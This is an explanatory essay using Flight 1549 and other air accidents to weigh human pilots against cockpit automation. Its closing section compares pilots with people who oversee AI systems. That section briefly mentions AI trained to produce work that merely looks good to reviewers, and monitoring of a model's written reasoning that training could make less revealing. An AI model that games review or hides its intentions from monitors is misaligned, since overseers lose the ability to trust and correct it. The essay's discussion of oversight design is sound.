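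Simulator experiments give the unions some support. In one that Sarter and colleagues cite, the airspeed readings became unreliable and a warning light came on. Two-pilot crews noticed the light before louder alarms sounded in 67 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for crews with one pilot resting and 33 percent for lone pilots. In another experiment, a lone pilot crash-landed after failing to lower the landing gear. Pilots with a colleague beside them made similar mistakes, but the colleague caught the errors. A third experiment gives the unions less support. When researchers moved the first officer to a separate room with a voice link, performance and workload barely changed, although the pilots disliked the arrangement and were sometimes unsure who was doing what.

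There is also nothing special about having two pilots. In half of the 14 rescues, the crew relied on extra pilots who happened to be aboard. Qantas 32 had five pilots on the flight deck, and on United 232 an off-duty instructor, Denny Fitch, worked the throttles. Flight 1549 had no extra pilot, and the 208 seconds between the bird strike and the ditching would have left hardly any time for one to help.

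### The European study of reduced crews

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out the most thorough test of a reduced-crew proposal after manufacturers approached it. The main proposal, "extended minimum-crew operations", would have one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. EASA also looked, in less detail, at flying whole trips with one pilot.

EASA's contractors reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, and ran a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and equipment failures. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

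*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the risks of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. A pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated in about 90 seconds on average, and the researchers found no sensor system as reliable. Nobody checks a lone pilot's decisions. In one simulator run, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. A second pilot who has been asleep can also have sleep inertia for up to 35 minutes. By a rough calculation, an A320 that lost both engines at 35,000 feet would glide for about 20 minutes, so that pilot might still be groggy at touchdown. However, sleep inertia had no measurable effect on the simulator crews' performance, though the experiment had few participants.

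The study leaves the proposal unproven but does not show that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use in place of the second pilot, so the researchers could not judge them. Flight 1549 has little bearing on this proposal because it lost its engines in the climb, when both pilots would still be at the controls under the proposal. It is relevant only to the more distant idea of flying the whole trip with one pilot.

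Both sides have a material interest in the outcome. The unions represent people whose jobs are at stake, and the International Transport Workers' Federation's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, calls reduced crewing "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". Airbus has airplanes to sell, and Aviation Week's *Single-Pilot Operations Are Under Increased Scrutiny* reports that it pitched FedEx a freighter version of the A350 that would enter service in 2026 with at least some approvals for reduced crews. Airbus has also presented reduced crews as a remedy for pilot fatigue, but an ALPA lawyer replied that the answer was better rest rules. Rutten and colleagues expected no real savings for airlines unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours.

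For now the unions have largely won. EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It turned to "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, which must be proven with two pilots before EASA will consider smaller crews. In the United States, 190 House members and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. The FAA also tightened its rules for some smaller jets by ending a 40-year-old single-pilot exemption that covered about 1,250 business aircraft, as Comoglio (2026) reported in September 2026 in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. But cockpit automation is continuing. That month, developers demonstrated AI systems in Cologne while EASA was moving toward specific requirements for them, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for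 More AI in the Cockpit*.

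## What are the objections to the argument?

People remember Flight 1549 because everyone lived. A fair test of the argument would also include crews who met similar trouble and did worse.

### A flight picked for its outcome

TransAsia Airways Flight 235, an ATR 72 with two propeller engines, took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015 with 58 people aboard. Thirty-seven seconds later, a faulty control unit feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so they gave no thrust. The left engine still worked, and an airliner can fly on one engine. But the captain announced "pull back number one" and reduced power on the left. The recorded sequence, which Code7700 reproduces, shows the other pilot confirming moments later that number two had failed, apparently without noticing that the captain had pulled back the wrong lever. The crew then shut down the working engine. The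 airplane stalled and crashed into a river, killing 43 people.

A third pilot was in the cockpit as an observer, so three people failed to catch the mistake in time. Eight seconds before the crash the captain said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," according to the South China Morning Post. He had failed a simulator check the year before because of "insufficient knowledge" of engine flameouts. After the crash, the public at first hailed him as a hero for steering away from buildings.

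Jeju Air Flight 2216 is a closer match to the Hudson flight, because birds hit both of its engines. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan, South Korea, ran off the runway and struck a concrete embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. Investigators found that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, but withheld the finding in July 2025 after victims' families objected, according to Insurance Journal's *A Year On, Jeju Air Crash Report Delayed* (2025). Arab News' *Jeju Air crash families denounce report blaming pilot error* reported that one pilot had proposed shutting down the right engine, but the flight data recorder showed that the left one was shut down. Chen's *Jeju Air Pilots Shut Off Wrong Engine Before Fatal Crash, Probe Says* reported that the left engine still had enough thrust for flight.

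If those findings hold, this crew had a flyable airplane and crashed because it shut down the wrong engine, as the TransAsia crew did. The findings remain provisional, and Jeju Air's pilots' union rejects them. Both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the crash. By late August 2026 the authorities had announced no formal cause, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026).

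The embankment complicates the comparison. It held antennas that guide landing airplanes, and South Korea's anti-corruption agency found that it broke rules requiring such structures to give way on impact. If the ground beyond the runway had been clear, many more people might have lived, and newspapers might have praised the belly landing. Flight 1549 came down near commuter ferries, which helped rescue its passengers. The number of survivors is therefore a poor measure of how well a crew performed, since it can make the crew look better or worse than it was.

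Sarter and colleagues tried to be more systematic. They compared three of the 14 rescues they studied with two fatal accidents in which the airplane had also lost all thrust.

| Flight | How it lost thrust | Height (feet) | Flying hours (captain, first officer) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | Storm water entered the engines | 16,500 | 13,410 and 12,000 | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 | 16,800 and 4,800 | 0 of 306 |
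| Scandinavian 751 | Ice entered the engines | about 3,000 | 8,020 and 3,015 | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | Ran out of fuel | 23,000 and 22,000 | 7,182 and 2,431 | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 | One engine failed, crew stopped the other | about 1,500 | 4,914 and 6,922 | 43 of 58 |

Researchers who compared five flights concluded that the successful crews communicated well and stayed calm, while the others showed confusion or panic. That is plausible, but the researchers knew who had died when they rated the crews, and five flights are too few to separate the effect of communication from that of height, weather or luck. Experience doesn't cleanly separate the two groups either, since the unsuccessful TransAsia pilots had more combined flying hours than the successful Scandinavian pilots.

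The crash of Tuninter 1153 is especially hard to blame on a lack of skill. Mechanics had fitted a fuel gauge meant for a smaller airplane, so the gauge still showed plenty of fuel after the tanks were empty. The crew kept trying to restart engines that had no fuel, much as Skiles tried to relight engines that were damaged internally. They glided for 16 minutes and hit the sea at 145 miles per hour (about 126 knots). Flight 1549 hit the Hudson at almost exactly the same speed, but the Tuninter airplane broke into three pieces.

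The best reply to this objection is that accident records are a biased sample. They always include a crew that shuts down the wrong engine and crashes, but probably omit one that notices the wrong lever moving and stops it. Sarter and colleagues draw on "Safety-II", the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's proposal to study the many flights that go well alongside the few that don't. One study they cite found that only 12 percent of flights fully followed the published path and heights for their arrival, so pilots and controllers are adjusting plans nearly all the time.

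The British pilots' union's figure of 157,000 interventions for each harmful pilot error suggests roughly what a full count would need to show. If removing pilots would remove all of their errors and interventions, they would still be worth having as long as more than one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident that software would have allowed. If the true share were one in 10,000, pilots would prevent about 16 accidents for each one they contributed to. Nobody knows the true share, and software would add errors of its own. But the break-even point is so low that neither a few terrible accidents nor the Hudson landing can settle whether pilots should be replaced.

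### Sudden handovers

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automation, because even a motivated person can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and an operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and those skills matter most. Bainbridge also thought it odd to train people to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a situation. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which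 rarely needs human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Air France Flight 447 fits her account closely. On 1 June 2009, less than five months after the Hudson landing, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped out of normal law, which removed the protection against stalling. The captain was on his rest break, and neither of the two copilots at the controls had trained to hand-fly at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

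The pilot flying made large rolling movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Sarter and colleagues think startle may have caused this. The airplane climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people aboard. Valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute. The crew had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, compared with Sullenberger's 208 seconds, but never recognized the stall. The stall warning may have confused them, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

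Flight 1549 is a weak counterexample because its crew never faced this kind of handover from automation. The birds struck during the climb, when both pilots were alert and neither had spent hours watching an autopilot. The airplane also stayed in normal law, the flight-control mode with full automatic protections. The crew's success can't show that a pilot will cope when automation disconnects in the middle of the night.

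Defenders of human command reply that Bainbridge's argument supports giving pilots more practice, not removing them. The investigation of Flight 1549 partly supports this reply. According to findings reproduced by the FAA (2025), training in touchdown techniques and in the visual illusions that can occur when landing on water would have better prepared the crew. If even Sullenberger's crew had useful things left to learn, ordinary crews presumably do too. But airlines also have to act on poor training results. TransAsia let its captain fly despite "continued difficulties" with emergencies in training, according to the Gulf Times.

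A second pilot may also reduce the shock of a handover. James Blundell, a human factors researcher at Cranfield University, studies how pilots react to events such as lightning strikes. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports his view that a human colleague can recognize when a pilot is startled and talk him through it. Researchers are testing whether cockpit sensors could detect this from signs such as facial temperature, gaze and speech, but Blundell said that work was at a very early stage.

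The reply is only partly convincing. Bainbridge's problem is worst when a machine does nearly everything and a person does the rest, so designers can avoid it either by giving the pilot more to do, as Sullenberger wants, or by automating the rest. Air France 447 is weak support for the first option because the pilots mainly needed to hold a steady pitch and thrust until the airspeed readings came back, which software could do. The case for practice is much stronger for emergencies like the Hudson landing, where no simple rule would have been enough.

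### Machines that land by themselves

The avionics company Garmin makes Autoland, a system that can take over and land an airplane after a pilot becomes incapacitated. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots, who were flying without passengers, put on oxygen masks. The airplane automatically began an emergency descent, and Autoland then engaged.

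Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* explains that Autoland chooses an airport based on distance, runway length and conditions, fuel and other factors. In that deployment, it chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there, lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked and shut down the engines. On the way, it broadcast synthetic voice messages that announced "pilot incapacitation" and counted down the minutes to landing.

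But the pilots were not incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reported that, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they chose to leave the system on and stood ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system did not allow partial use. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation.

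This is good evidence that a machine can complete an emergency landing, but weaker evidence that it can do so without people, since two pilots watched throughout and had decided to let it continue. Autoland also gave controllers a false report of the crew's condition. The error did no apparent harm, although the tower closed the airport to other traffic.

The obvious reply is that the King Air had working engines, undamaged controls and a choice of runways. An airplane with engine power can circle, climb away from a bad approach or go somewhere else, and Flight 1549 could do none of these. Autoland can also select only airports, so it shares the main weakness of the emergency landing planners.

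Some researchers have set out to remove that weakness. Grainger College of Engineering's *Illinois Researchers Creating Advanced Autopilot to Mimic the "Sully Factor"* (2020) describes a project at the University of Illinois and Georgia Tech, funded by the US National Science Foundation. The planned autopilot would combine camera images, maps and onboard sensors, and would abandon the original flight objective if it no longer made sense. It could then choose to land away from an airport, the decision Sullenberger thought an engineered mode would leave out.

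The project builds partly on adaptive control. An ordinary controller is designed for an airplane that responds to commands more or less as expected. An adaptive controller compares the airplane's motion with what its model predicts, estimates what has changed and adjusts its commands to compensate. Naira Hovakimyan, one of the project's leaders, had worked for about 15 years on a version called L1 adaptive control, which NASA tested on a small-scale model of an airliner and the US Air Force tested on a Learjet and an F-16. Adaptive control could help keep a damaged airplane controllable, but choosing where to land it is a separate problem. The project's announcement describes solving that problem as a goal and gives no results.

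Hovakimyan said Sullenberger took 32 seconds to understand the failure and decide on the river, and that software could respond instantly. The cockpit recording strengthens her case for speed because it suggests the decision took longer. Sullenberger first mentioned the Hudson to the controller a full minute after the bird strike. Hovakimyan's colleague Lui Sha made what may be the better argument, that "We cannot all be Captain Sully." An autopilot can save lives if it performs better than the crew aboard, even if it can't match Sullenberger. On TransAsia 235, a system that only prevented the crew from shutting down the one working engine might have been enough.

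The reply that Autoland performs an easier task is correct, but it describes only what machines can do so far. It doesn't show that landing without thrust, away from a runway, will always require a person.

### Supervising AI is a different job

Sullenberger had decades of practice and direct control of the plane. He could feel the engines fail, and he had three and a half minutes to respond. Someone who supervises an advanced AI system may have few of these advantages.

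The least obvious difference between Sullenberger and a person who approves an AI system's work is practice. Sullenberger had never lost an engine, but he had landed thousands of times and could tell at once how well he had judged each landing. Gary Klein, whose model of expert decisions seems to fit Sullenberger well, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 2009 that expert intuition should be trusted only where the environment is regular and people get good feedback. A person who approves an AI system's medical summaries or computer code may learn months later that one was wrong, or may never find out. By then the developer may have replaced the system with one that makes different mistakes.

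People overseeing AI also have different controls from pilots. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to override its output and stop it, much as a pilot can disconnect the autopilot. But the pilot can then fly the airplane, while someone who halts an AI agent halfway through rewriting a large program may be unable to finish the work or even tell what state it is in. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in 1983, writing that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person watching cannot check them properly and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

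An AI system's failures can be harder to notice than an engine's. Sullenberger felt the thumps and the loss of thrust, and called out the failure of both engines, according to the FAA. A wrong answer from an AI system can be as fluent as a right one. Inspecting an engine also doesn't change how it behaves, whereas training that rewards an AI system for passing human review can teach it to produce work that merely looks good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that overseers can sometimes catch bad intentions by reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they act. They also warned that this opportunity is fragile, because changes in training could make the written reasoning less revealing.

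The comparison is more mixed on time. An AI agent can send money or delete files before anyone reacts, but a person reviewing a research report might have days, far longer than Sullenberger had. For reviewers, the problem is usually volume. Someone with hundreds of outputs to approve is like the operator Bainbridge described, watching a display where little seems to happen.

Supporters of human oversight can accept all this and treat the differences as design requirements. If overseers lack practice, their employers can slip known errors into the work they review and tell them afterward which ones they missed. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. Designers can make an AI agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible, and keep copies of its work so people can undo the rest. They can also keep its tasks narrow enough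 for a person to take over.

These measures cost money and take time, so they give up some of the speed that made automation attractive. They are also much better at giving people control and time to act than at helping them notice a failure. Delaying a payment gives a reviewer time to check it, but a delay doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell a sound proof or a safe drug design from a flawed one. That reviewer would need other tools, such as a second system that checks the first, and would then have to decide how far to trust the second system.

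Designers may not take the requirements seriously until late. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with machines at the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, told Communications of the ACM that designers of automated systems commonly have "a blind spot for human interaction". Her example was self-driving cars, whose developers put off studying how the cars would deal with people to work on detecting and navigating the road. She said they are now discovering that driving among people is the harder problem.
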